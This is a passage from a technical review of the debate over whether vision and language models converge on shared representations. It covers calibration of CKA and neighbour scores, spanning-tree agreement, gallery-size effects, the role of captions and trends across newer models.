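Shi and colleagues accept that chance inflates CKA but dispute what Gröger and colleagues conclude from the correction. They object that when the score is a maximum over layers, calibration can subtract the chance level of one pair of layers from the agreement found at another. The chance level of the neighbour score is the same for every pair of layers, but that of CKA varies because some layers spread their variation over more directions than others. Shuffling the captions and taking the maximum again therefore tends to select the layers with the highest chance level,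 which need not be the layers where the models really match.

In the invented case above, suppose the small model's best match of 0.60 came from layers with a threshold of 0.30, and the large model's 0.70 from layers with a threshold of 0.35, while the thresholds of 0.40 and 0.62 came from other layers. Calibrated at the layers that produced the best matches, the scores would be 0.43 and 0.54, so the larger model would agree more after all.

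To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues ranked the models in each of four language model families by size and correlated that ranking with the best CKA, averaging over the vision models. BLOOMZ is a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, LLaMA-1 is the LLaMA of the 2024 study, and Pythia is a suite of models built to study the effects of scale.

| Family | Parameters | Trend in best CKA | After calibration |
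|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the three families that lost their trend, the threshold grew at least as fast as the CKA score. In Pythia, the score grew almost four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend survived. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted a drop for Pythia too, but the result still fits their explanation. They could also forecast the thresholds from each model's features alone. They used these forecasts and the raw scores to predict which of two Pythia comparisons would score higher after calibration. This method gave a prediction in 352 of 357 cases, and all 352 were correct.

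When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the CKA trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The mechanism looks sound, but the evidence for its effect on the overall trend is thinner. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA supplied only three sizes each. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six, and the reversal from 0.68 to −0.85 is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it came out at −0.88. Removing the mismatch between layers was therefore not enough to preserve the trend for LLaMA-1.

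The two papers also differ on the version of CKA with a built-in correction for chance. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so by Shi and colleagues' account calibration should not change its trend. In their four model families, calibration changed the trend by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. This may be because Gröger and colleagues correlated capability across all the families together, whereas Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family.

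A trend that survives calibration can still depend on how the vectors are prepared. When Shi and colleagues truncated extreme values, as in the 2024 study, and subtracted the average shuffled score, agreement at the middle layers rose with the size of the BLOOMZ models, with a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When they left out the truncation and only scaled the vectors, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, so the neighbour score was no more robust than CKA here. This result covers one model family at one depth.

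Calibrating the maximum is still a fair test of whether two models are related at all, because a high score is weak evidence if shuffled captions can produce one nearly as high. The objection applies to using the size of the calibrated score to track growth. Fixing the layers beforehand seems safer for that purpose, but it requires deciding which layers to fix.

### Agreement in spanning trees

You et al. challenge the Aristotelian hypothesis on different grounds. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. When the trend persists in one measure but not the other, either difference could be responsible. A fair comparison needs a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

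You et al. propose measuring agreement with minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all 1,024 items, so that there is a path from any item to any other, using links with the smallest possible total length. It always has 1,023 links. One way to build it is to go through all pairs from the closest to the furthest, adding a link whenever it joins two parts that are still separate. You et al. build one tree from the vision model's distances and another from the language model's, then calculate the share of links that appear in both. Once the trees are built, the lengths of the links don't affect this share.

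After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure. But across these pairs, the tree score was almost perfectly correlated with the neighbour score (0.968), so the two may measure much the same thing.

Shi and colleagues regard the tree score as mostly a repetition of the neighbour score with $k = 1$, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, one could add it, remove a longer link that had become unnecessary, and get a shorter tree. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any minimum spanning tree. They made up 84 to 85 percent of the links in the trees of the vision and language models, and about 88 percent of the links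 that both trees shared.

Nearest-neighbour links make up 88 percent of the shared links, but they would make up about 85 percent even if the models agreed equally often on every kind of link. These figures suggest that the models agree only somewhat less often on the remaining links. Shi and colleagues tested those links separately and found more overlap than chance would give in 93 percent of the pairs at the middle layers and in all of them at the last layer. They could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, and You and colleagues' case for global convergence depends on that growth.

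Even perfect agreement on the trees would leave a lot undetermined. In the map of Europe cut up along its borders, most of the tree's links join towns in the same country, so scrambling the countries would leave those links unchanged. Only a few dozen links are needed to join the countries together, and the tree doesn't specify which direction one country lies from another.

### Untrained networks can agree too

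Shuffling shows how much agreement arises when the items don't correspond. But measuring how much arises without any learning requires a different comparison, naturally with networks whose weights are still random.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of the same models. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

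These scores are uncalibrated, and with only 800 problems and layers thousands of dimensions wide, the CKA expected by chance could be high. It would be higher still for the untrained models if their variation is spread over more directions than that of the trained ones. But the overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). With five neighbours among 800 problems, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.006, so chance agreement from wide layers can't fully explain why the untrained models scored higher.

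A likely reason is that both models in each pair received the same text. Problems with similar wording enter a network as similar inputs, and even random weights preserve some of that similarity, so two random networks can agree on which problems are alike. Comparing against a shuffled baseline wouldn't correct for this agreement, because shuffling also breaks the match between the inputs.

The 0.864 figure does not apply to comparisons between vision and language models. One network receives pixels and the other receives words, so two untrained networks have no common input to copy. Usama and Chang tested no image models, and their result is no reason to expect a random vision model and a random language model to score anywhere near 0.16 on the neighbour score.

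The cross-modal floor could be somewhat higher than the shuffled one. Photographs of football matches contain a lot of green, and their captions share words like "match" and "club". An untrained vision model could group the green pictures together, an untrained language model could group the captions that share words, and the two would agree a little without having learned anything about football. Finding out how much of the agreement between trained models is of this kind would require running untrained models of both types on the same photographs and captions.

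## How fine the agreement is

Two models can agree far more often than chance and still share only a crude sorting of the pictures. One photograph in the Wikipedia set is captioned "2004 Volvo S80 S Automatic 2.4 Rear Taken in Warwick". OpenLLaMA's closest match among the 1,024 captions of the original gallery was about a 1995 Holden station wagon. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to half a million, the closest match was about the same Volvo in the same town, photographed from the front.

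The two Volvo captions differ by one word, but the photographs show opposite ends of a car, so a vision model is more likely to choose the rear of another car. In the small gallery, both models might choose the Holden, and that match would show only that both can distinguish cars from everything else.

A captioned photograph of a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog shows the same effect. In the small gallery, the language model's ten nearest captions included a Swiss mountain, a street in Vienna and a brewpub. Among a million captions, the ten nearest included a beach on Schiermonnikoog, a map of its national park and lighthouses on other islands. These match the caption much better, but a map does not look like a photograph of a lighthouse.

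### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger galleries, up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, because copies would have produced easy matches. This cut the Wikipedia pool from 3.58 million pairs to 2.39 million. ("Coat of arms" alone had appeared as a caption 2,716 times.)

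The models were a mid-sized DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours counted | Score, 1,024 items | Chance | Score, 15 million items | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

With one neighbour, a score of 0.058 means the models picked the same item for about 59 of the 1,024 queries. In the largest gallery, they did so for about one query. That is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues found that most matches in the largest galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

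The decline doesn't seem to depend on the choice of models or layers. It also occurred with larger versions of both models, with language models from two other families, and with CLIP in place of DINOv2. Neither choosing the best layers afresh at each gallery size nor calibration changed the pattern. Captions of about 500 words raised the scores but didn't stop the decline. Koepke and colleagues saw the same decline when they compared text with video and text with audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

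A score could also fall simply because picking the same item out of a million is harder than picking it out of a thousand. To check this, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality as the Wikipedia gallery grew. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement is easier for these pairs because each shares a design and a training method. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't, agreed less, but their agreement also held up well. Agreement within a modality never fell by more than half, while agreement between text and vision fell about fiftyfold.

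This control is imperfect because two vision models receive the same pixels and two language models receive the same words, while a photograph and its caption share only part of their information. This limits how closely text and vision models can agree. The same-modality ceiling shows that the neighbour score can stay high in a dense gallery, but text and vision models should not be expected to reach it.

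The result changes if the number of neighbours grows with the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1 percent, which is 10,000 neighbours in a gallery of a million, the score stayed roughly level. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1 percent, so the 2024 study had measured agreement about broad neighbourhoods. The shared neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are broad too. They are local compared with the whole gallery, but the nearest 1 percent of a large collection could include every car in it.

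### When one caption fits many pictures

A neighbour score can also fall because the gallery contains several images for each caption, which has nothing to do with fine detail. Koepke and colleagues took a dataset with 12 generated images per caption and added them to the gallery one at a time. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012. As images accumulated, the vision model's list of neighbours filled up with other images of the same caption. The language model had only one copy of each caption, so its list had to contain different captions.

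CKA on the same data stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59, so the overall relation between the two spaces had hardly changed. The first version of the paper presented the drop as further evidence against convergence, but the current version treats it as a limitation of the neighbour score. That seems right, and it means that a low neighbour score need not reflect a disagreement about the world. This limitation probably doesn't explain the decline in the large galleries, because Koepke and colleagues had removed repeated captions from them.

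### What a larger gallery tests

Shi and colleagues reply that keeping $k$ fixed while the gallery grows changes the question. They base this argument on a theorem they call the crossing law.

A photograph has ten nearest neighbours in the vision model, and its matching caption has ten in the language model. Shi and colleagues prove that the expected number of neighbours that differ between these lists can be approximated by drawing a boundary around the caption in the language model's space. The boundary is chosen so that the expected number of the vision model's neighbours outside it equals the expected number of other items inside it. This number is close to the expected number of differing neighbours. If it is 9, the theorem guarantees that the true expectation is within about 2 of it. The neighbour score therefore depends on how many items cross the boundary, which depends on how crowded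 the space near the boundary is.

As the gallery grows, two models can share fewer nearest neighbours even if neither model changes. Suppose that in a small gallery the tenth-nearest item is at a distance of 0.50 and the twentieth at 0.60. If the two models' distances typically differ by 0.03, the models will share most of their ten nearest neighbours. In a much larger gallery, the tenth might be at 0.200 and the twentieth at 0.206, so the same difference of 0.03 would move many items into or out of the nearest ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fall found by Koepke and colleagues is "at least partly" an effect of scale.

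But a larger gallery does not have to lower the score. If the models' distances also differ less for items that are closer together, the agreement can survive. Shi and colleagues conjecture three outcomes as the gallery grows without limit:

- The score approaches 1 if the two spaces match up to a local change of scale.
- It settles somewhere between 0 and 1 if one space is a smoothly distorted version of the other.
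- It falls to 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together.

They haven't fully proved this, but they consider the decline for text and vision consistent with the third outcome. Cases like the Volvo would produce it, because the language model puts the front and the rear in almost the same place and a vision model doesn't.

Their own measurements also show that the decline depends on the models. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short human-written captions, and increased the gallery from 256 to 16,384 images while counting ten neighbours. The median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The table gives the slope of log score against log gallery size, and the effect on the score that this slope implies when the gallery doubles.

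| Models compared | Median slope | Change when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The same language model trained from different random seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance | −1.00 | −50% |

The scale changed equally for all these pairs, so scale alone cannot explain why agreement between text and vision declined so steeply. A larger gallery seems to reveal an existing disagreement at short distances.

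The slope of −0.57 also implies that some agreement extends below any fixed set of large categories, weakening as the distinctions get finer. If, at the opposite extreme, the two models shared only a fixed set of broad categories, doubling the gallery would double the number of items in each category and halve the chance of picking the same ones within it. The score would then halve with each doubling, as chance does, but it actually falls by only about a third.

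When Shi and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at a fixed share of the gallery, the scores were again nearly stable, and those for 100 neighbours were within 4 percent of those for ten at the same share. They had also planned to test whether the crossing law could predict scores on new data, but they did not run the test because none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check. The theorem shows what determines the overlap under its assumptions, but how much of the fall in the 15-million gallery is due to scale has not been measured.

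Both groups therefore accept that text and vision models agree about broad neighbourhoods at a level that hardly depends on the size of the gallery, and that they agree much less about the very closest items in a dense one. Koepke and colleagues describe this as two different ways of organising the world, while Shi and colleagues describe it as two tests at different scales. Under either description, someone using one model to check the other can interpret an agreement score only if they know what share of the gallery counts as near.

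### Categories and the pictures inside them

The Wikipedia pairs have no labels to show where broad agreement ends, so Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, whose photographs belong to 1,000 known classes. They had Gemini, a Google model, describe each photograph in about 500 words, then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models given the descriptions. They calibrated the scores by shuffling, then divided them by the scores of pairs of vision models on the same photographs.

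| Measure | What it compares | Text–vision score as a share of the vision–vision score |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | mainly the largest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA between classes | distances between class averages | about 84% |
| RSA within classes | distances between photographs of one class | 77–85% |
| RSA over all photographs | the order of all distances | 51–58% |

The percentage for distances between classes comes from comparing a correlation of 0.79 with the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The percentages depend somewhat on which pair of vision models serves as the ceiling, because some pairs agree more closely than others. Over all photographs, RSA was about 0.95 for two models from the same family but about 0.82 for DINOv2 and DINOv3.

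To find out why CKA and RSA give such different results, Koepke and colleagues looked at the directions in which each model's vectors vary. The first direction is the one in which the vectors vary most, the second is the one at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The researchers kept only the first few directions in both models, recomputed the distances, and correlated one model's distances with the other's. For DINOv2 and the small OpenLLaMA, the correlation peaked at 0.75 with three directions, then fell as they added more, reaching 0.55 with all of them.

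Those three directions carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA but only 27 percent of one model's variation and 31 percent of the other's. CKA therefore mostly compares the part on which the models agree, which is why it looks so favourable. The peak was at three directions in 23 of 24 comparisons across the 12 language models. The paper doesn't identify the three directions, but contrasts such as animals against artefacts are plausible candidates.

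Koepke and colleagues argue that the remaining directions contain more than noise, because the distances within each model keep getting closer to that model's full set of distances as more directions are added. Adding a model's own noise would have the same effect, so this is weak evidence. Their comparison of models of the same kind is more convincing. Adding all the directions lowered the correlation by only 0.02 for two vision models and 0.003 for two language models, so these pairs share most of the detail on which text and vision models differ.

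The within-class result is harder to reconcile with this account. Relative to the ceiling, agreement is about as high for photographs of the same class as for class averages, and much higher than for all photographs taken together. If the gap between text and vision were largest where the structure is finest, as Koepke and colleagues write, photographs of the same class should show the worst agreement.

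One possible explanation is that RSA over all photographs hardly tests fine distinctions within a class. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so nearly all of the score depends on comparing photographs of different things, such as whether a beagle on a lawn is more like a sheep on a lawn or a cat on a sofa. Averaging the photographs of a class removes the setting, and comparing beagles only with beagles removes the need to weigh species against setting. The models may disagree most when they have to weigh one kind of similarity against another. The paper does not test this. It also selected layers separately for the within-class measure, so the rows of the table don't all describe the same part of each network.

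The good agreement within classes may also depend heavily on the descriptions. A 500-word description can mention that the beagle is lying down, faces left and wears a red collar. A language model that sorts beagles by these details is using information that Gemini extracted from the picture. This shows that the language model can organise visual descriptions somewhat as a vision model organises images, but not that it had learned anything about the arrangement of beagles beforehand.

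The neighbour score also depends on how many pictures of each class the gallery contains. Pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 with one photograph per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty, because all ten neighbours each model picked could then be from the right class. Two models can therefore get a high neighbour score on a gallery with many pictures per class just by recognising the class.

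### About a hundred dimensions, in the later layers

The shared structure seems to extend beyond three directions, since discarding too many of the others loses shared neighbours. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors of vision and language models in a similar way and then computed the ordinary neighbour score. On the Wikipedia pairs, about 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement, compared with 1,536 to 5,120 in the original language models, but much stronger compression made the score collapse.

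The two results concern different comparisons. Three coordinates may be enough to rank all pairs of photographs roughly from most to least alike. Identifying an item's ten nearest neighbours takes about a hundred coordinates, because with only three, too many items are in nearly the same place. The shared part is therefore a small fraction of each model, but it contains more than the distinction between animals and artefacts.

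For some models, keeping only 40 percent of the variation slightly raised the neighbour score. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the discarded part is mostly noise or specific to one modality. In the ImageNet results, models of the same kind agreed on the discarded part, so it is more likely to be specific to one modality, at least for long descriptions.

Text and vision models agree mainly in their later layers, but models of the same kind can agree much earlier. A language model and a text-embedding model (a language model trained further to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors) shared about half their neighbours across many early and middle layers. A plausible reason is that early layers stay close to the input, and these two models take in the same words, while a vision model takes in pixels.

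### Compared with models trained on captions

Agreement between models of the same kind may be too demanding a ceiling, and chance is a very low bar. Herbst and colleagues add two intermediate references. The first is a pair of untrained networks, which could show how much agreement arises without learning. The second is models trained on images and captions together. They show the untrained networks' scores only in a graph and do not discuss them, so they use the second reference for their numerical comparisons.

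These include CLIP, SigLIP 2 (a newer Google model of the same type), and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding. For each model, Herbst and colleagues compared the neighbours among its image vectors with those among its text vectors. Besides COCO and the Wikipedia pairs, they used DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, detailed captions written by people.

| Models | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
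| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Separately trained text and vision models | 0.143 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| Two models of the same kind | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The Wikipedia figure in the third row is for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B. On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs scored higher than both CLIP and SigLIP 2. These pairs combined a DINO model with a text-embedding model, and neither model was trained on matched images and captions.

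Some pairs of separately trained text and vision models agree more than CLIP's text and image networks, which were trained together, but CLIP's training did not directly reward this kind of agreement. It matched photographs with captions but did not require two photographs to be as close to each other as their captions are. CLIP's text network is also much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter language models in the best pairs, and it accepts only 77 tokens at a time, so Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions and average the pieces. The length limit may have hurt CLIP's results on DOCCI, but it would have had little effect on COCO, whose captions are short.

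Qwen3-VL-Embedding is the more useful reference because it received the same DOCCI photographs and captions. It reached 0.445, so the captions contain enough information for much closer agreement than separately trained models usually reach. At least some of the remaining gap must come from how the models arrange the information rather than from what the captions leave out.

All these scores count ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they again measure agreement over broad neighbourhoods. Herbst and colleagues confirmed on DOCCI that the scores stay fairly stable when the gallery and the number of neighbours shrink together. They did not test whether the pairs above 0.3 would still agree in a gallery of millions.

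### What a vision model could mark right or wrong

A substitute for ground truth has to be reliable at the level of detail being tested. A vision model could probably be used to check broad categories. If a language model placed captions about dogs among captions about furniture, it would disagree with DINOv2, and this would be informative because such models normally agree on broad categories. The first version of the paper by Koepke and colleagues reports that, on ImageNet, vision and language models reliably retrieve a neighbour of the correct class but rarely the same photograph.

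Relations between categories are less certain. The class distances in the two kinds of model have a correlation of 0.79, which is high enough to detect a language model whose whole arrangement of animals is badly off, but too low to settle a single comparison, such as whether dogs belong closer to wolves or to cats. Many such comparisons would differ between the two models even if the language model had made no mistake.

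Using the vision model to check order within a category would often count good answers as wrong. A language model that puts the rear of a Volvo next to the front of the same Volvo has made no error about cars. Yet in a gallery of 15 million, almost none of the nearest neighbours it chose would match DINOv2's. Long descriptions might make the check more workable, but they would also supply much of the order being tested.

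Questions of degree and position need still more detail. In the probing study of 39,585 places, researchers could use the known coordinates to detect that a predicted latitude was a few degrees off. Agreement at the level of the nearest 1 percent would cover about 400 places around each one, which might be enough to identify the country or region but not how far north a town lies within it.

Researchers also have the least need for substitute ground truth on categories, because ImageNet already has class labels and dictionaries already define a beagle as a dog. A vision model could still help with groupings that nobody has labelled, such as kinds of scene.

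## What the captions contribute

In these comparisons, the language model receives a caption instead of the photograph, written from the picture by a person or by a model that can process images. A cross-modal score therefore measures both how the language model arranges sentences and how well the captions preserve the similarities between the pictures.

Changing only the captions changes the score. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia photographs and the same language models, but had Gemini write new captions. Even the shortest kind, a single sentence of fewer than 15 words, gave closer agreement with DINOv2 than the original captions did. The originals often name things nobody could see in the picture, such as the year a Volvo was made, while Gemini was told to describe only visible things, such as objects, colours and spatial relationships.

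### How much the words do by themselves

The most direct way to measure how much the captions contribute would be to leave out the language model. One could count the words in each caption, treat captions that share many words as similar, and compute the neighbour score between these counts and the vision model. A slightly stronger baseline would average fixed word vectors, which place "puppy" near "dog" without processing the sentence. If word counts reached 0.10 where OpenLLaMA reaches 0.135, most of the agreement would come from captions that share words. A literature search found no such baseline for text and vision models. Shuffling the captions can't replace it, because shuffling also moves each caption's words to the wrong photograph.

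In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) measured agreement between text-only and vision models using 1,000 captioned COCO photographs. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, then correlated the predicted and actual values on held-out items. They repeated this with captions that kept only the nouns, only the nouns and verbs, or all the words in random order.

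None of the three kinds of damage significantly lowered the score when BLOOM and OpenLLaMA were used to predict DINOv2's vectors. A scrambled caption contains exactly the same words as the original in a different order. So for these models, the information a caption gives about the picture seems to depend mostly on which words it contains, and the nouns alone may be nearly enough.

In the other direction, predicting the language model's vectors from the vision model's, all three kinds of damage lowered the score, and scrambling lowered it most. He et al. conclude that the agreement depends on meaning, not surface form. But scrambling also changes the target, because the language model's vector for a jumbled sentence partly reflects the jumbling, which no photograph contains information about. Predicting the vision model's vectors is the cleaner test because the target stays the same.

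The result depends on the language model. With three other families (Qwen, Microsoft's Phi-3 and the small SmolLM models), all three kinds of damage lowered the score in both directions, so word order contributes something in those models. The published statistics show how consistent the drops were across eight pairs of models, but not how large they were. None of these tests is a word-count baseline, since even a scrambled caption passes through a trained network that may have learned that "puppy" and "dog" have similar meanings.

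He and colleagues also altered the photographs. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably lower agreement with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. Removing the background lowered agreement, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. One would expect this if agreement depends on what captions mention, which is mostly foreground objects. Removing colour did cause a small drop with the other three model families, and He and colleagues suggest this is because the captions contain colour words.

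### The information cap

Captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and this limits how closely the two models can agree. Call the image $X$, its caption $Y$, the vision model $f$ and the language model $g$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A standard result called the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(f(X);\, g(Y)) \le I(X;\, Y)$$

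The two models' vectors cannot share more information than the image and the caption do. A language model may have learned in training what a Volvo S80 looks like, and can use that to place the caption near captions about similar cars. But if the caption doesn't mention the weather, the model cannot determine whether the sun was shining.

The 2024 study acknowledged this limit. Its mathematical argument for convergence assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, and captions clearly do not. The study left open whether the limit matters in practice.

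A short calculation, which is not from any of the papers, gives a sense of how little information a neighbour score can require. Suppose the captions revealed only which of 16 equal groups each of the 1,024 photographs belonged to, and the vision model always found its ten nearest neighbours within the right group. Each photograph would have 63 companions. The language model could not tell these apart, so it would in effect pick ten of them at random, and the expected score would be

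$$\frac{k}{g-1} = \frac{10}{63} \approx 0.16$$

where $g$ is the size of a group. That happens to be the top score in the 2024 study. Real captions contain more than a choice among 16 groups, and real vision models don't respect any grouping perfectly, so this is not a reconstruction of what happened. It does mean that a score of 0.16 doesn't require captions that preserve much detail.

Under the same formula, the cap doesn't translate into a single maximum score. With groups of 11, every photograph would have exactly ten companions, so the group label alone would be enough for a perfect score of 1.

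Shared information doesn't guarantee agreement. Koepke and colleagues point out that a text listing every pixel value of a photograph would contain everything in the image. But nobody would expect a language model to arrange such lists of numbers the way a vision model arranges pictures. A low score can therefore mean that the caption left something out, or that the language model organises the same information differently.

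### Longer descriptions help up to a point

If missing information holds agreement down, fuller captions should raise it. The 2024 study tested this with the Densely Captioned Images dataset, in which people described each photograph at length. A Llama 3 model was told to summarise the descriptions to various lengths while keeping as much of the important visual information as possible. Averaged over the models, agreement rose with caption length.

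Herbst and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to shorten the long DOCCI captions to 75, 50, 25 and 10 percent of their length. Agreement fell, but the ranking of the model pairs hardly changed.

Koepke and colleagues extended the test to much longer texts. They used Gemini to describe each ImageNet photograph at seven lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement between DINOv2 and 12 language models rose with the length of the description, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. For photographs within a single class, it levelled off at about 100 words.

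The results for the Wikipedia photographs were similar. As the descriptions got longer, RSA between the language models and DINOv2 rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain beyond about 250 words. RSA between different language models was between 0.92 and 0.99 at every length. With the original Wikipedia captions, two language models from different families reached an RSA of only 0.75, so those captions are apparently hard to interpret consistently even for language models alone. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions in their calibrated rerun of the 2024 experiment, and Koepke and colleagues argue that this limited how much agreement the rerun could find.

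Koepke and colleagues conclude from the plateau that missing descriptions are no longer the bottleneck, and that the two kinds of model organise the same content differently. This is plausible, but the plateau alone doesn't establish it. Gemini wrote the longest version under instructions to keep adding detail about textures, materials and lighting until the text reached 1,000 words, and much of that detail may do little to distinguish one picture from another. The language model's vector is also an average over all the tokens, so a decisive detail has less weight in a long text than in a short one. The high agreement among language models shows that they process long texts consistently, but not that the texts contain the missing visual detail, because any detail left out of a text is unavailable to all of them.

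The better evidence is the earlier result for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which reached closer agreement than separately trained models with the same DOCCI captions.

### Several captions for one picture

Nearly all of these tests pair each photograph with exactly one caption. Outside such datasets, one picture has many valid descriptions, and a caption like "Town hall" fits thousands of pictures. Before Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from the English Wikipedia data, 24.6 percent of the images had more than one caption, and 7.1 percent of the captions belonged to more than one image.

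The earlier test with 12 generated images per caption used one half of the CycleReward dataset. In the other half, each real photograph has 11 generated captions. As these captions were added to the gallery, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

The cause is the same as before, with the two models' roles reversed. A caption's ten other versions for the same image can fill all ten places in the language model's list. Scores also fell on real Wikipedia data with up to five captions per image, or five images per caption.

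Counting the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten items didn't prevent the fall, but counting every item within a fixed distance and treating all the captions of one picture as a single item did. CKA and RSA also hardly moved, with CKA staying between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. Koepke and colleagues therefore blame the protocol, which assumes that each item has one counterpart.

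He and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors for several captions of one photograph, and agreement rose with each caption they added. To go beyond COCO's five human captions, they had Gemini paraphrase them. When they predicted the language model's vectors from the vision model's, the gains continued up to about ten captions. Averaging the vectors for several images generated from one caption also helped, up to about seven images. When they shuffled the image-caption pairs, agreement stayed around zero however many vectors they averaged, so averaging does not raise the score by itself.

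The two results are compatible. Koepke et al. added the extra captions as separate items, which can displace one another from the set of nearest neighbours. He et al. merged the captions into one vector per photograph, which restores the one-to-one pairing. Their measures, linear prediction and CKA, also don't count neighbours.

Averaging may help for two reasons. Five people mention different things, so their captions together contain more information about the picture than any one of them. Averaging also cancels out accidents of wording. The paraphrases help separate these reasons because Gemini wrote them from the human captions alone and could add nothing new about the photograph. If the gain from five to ten captions came from the paraphrases, at least that part of the improvement must be due to wording. In that case, a single caption understates agreement partly because of how its writer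 happened to phrase it.

He and colleagues also tested whether the score responds to how well a text fits a picture. They used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. For every pair of models, the vectors of the preferred images agreed better with those of the prompts than the vectors of the rejected images did. He and colleagues see this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions. The information cap also predicts this result, because people probably tend to prefer the image that shows more of what the prompt mentions. The preferred images then share more information with their prompts, which would increase even a fairly coarse form of agreement.

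### Whether better language models still agree more

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement with vision models will keep rising as language models improve, as it did among the models of the 2024 study. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models: 19 from the 2024 study and 36 others, up to 2025 releases such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line that predicts agreement with DINOv2 from the benchmark scores of the 19 older models, then applied that line to the newer ones. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, the measure used earlier for probes:

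$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a newer model's actual agreement, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average agreement of the newer models. A negative value means the old line predicts worse than guessing that average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, older models | $R^2$, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
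| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | school science | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to what language models are trained to do, and fails for the other four. Koepke and colleagues describe agreement as saturating. They checked whether instruction tuning or other later training caused this, but newer models without such training also fit the old line badly, with values from −1.34 to −5.11 on those four benchmarks. The four sizes of DINOv2 gave similar results. With calibrated CKA and RSA, the old line failed on all six benchmarks.

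A negative $R^2$ is weaker evidence of a plateau than it may seem, because it shows only that the line fitted to the older models predicts the newer ones poorly. Agreement may still rise with benchmark score. Suppose older models with benchmark scores of 40 and 60 percent had agreement scores of 0.12 and 0.14, and newer models with benchmark scores of 80 and 90 percent had agreement scores of 0.140 and 0.145. The line would predict 0.16 and 0.17 for the newer models, so $R^2$ would be far below zero, even though the newer model with the higher benchmark score also had higher agreement. The smoothed curves that Koepke and colleagues drew through all 55 models are more direct evidence of a plateau. For both CKA and RSA, the curves flatten over the range of the newer models on every benchmark.

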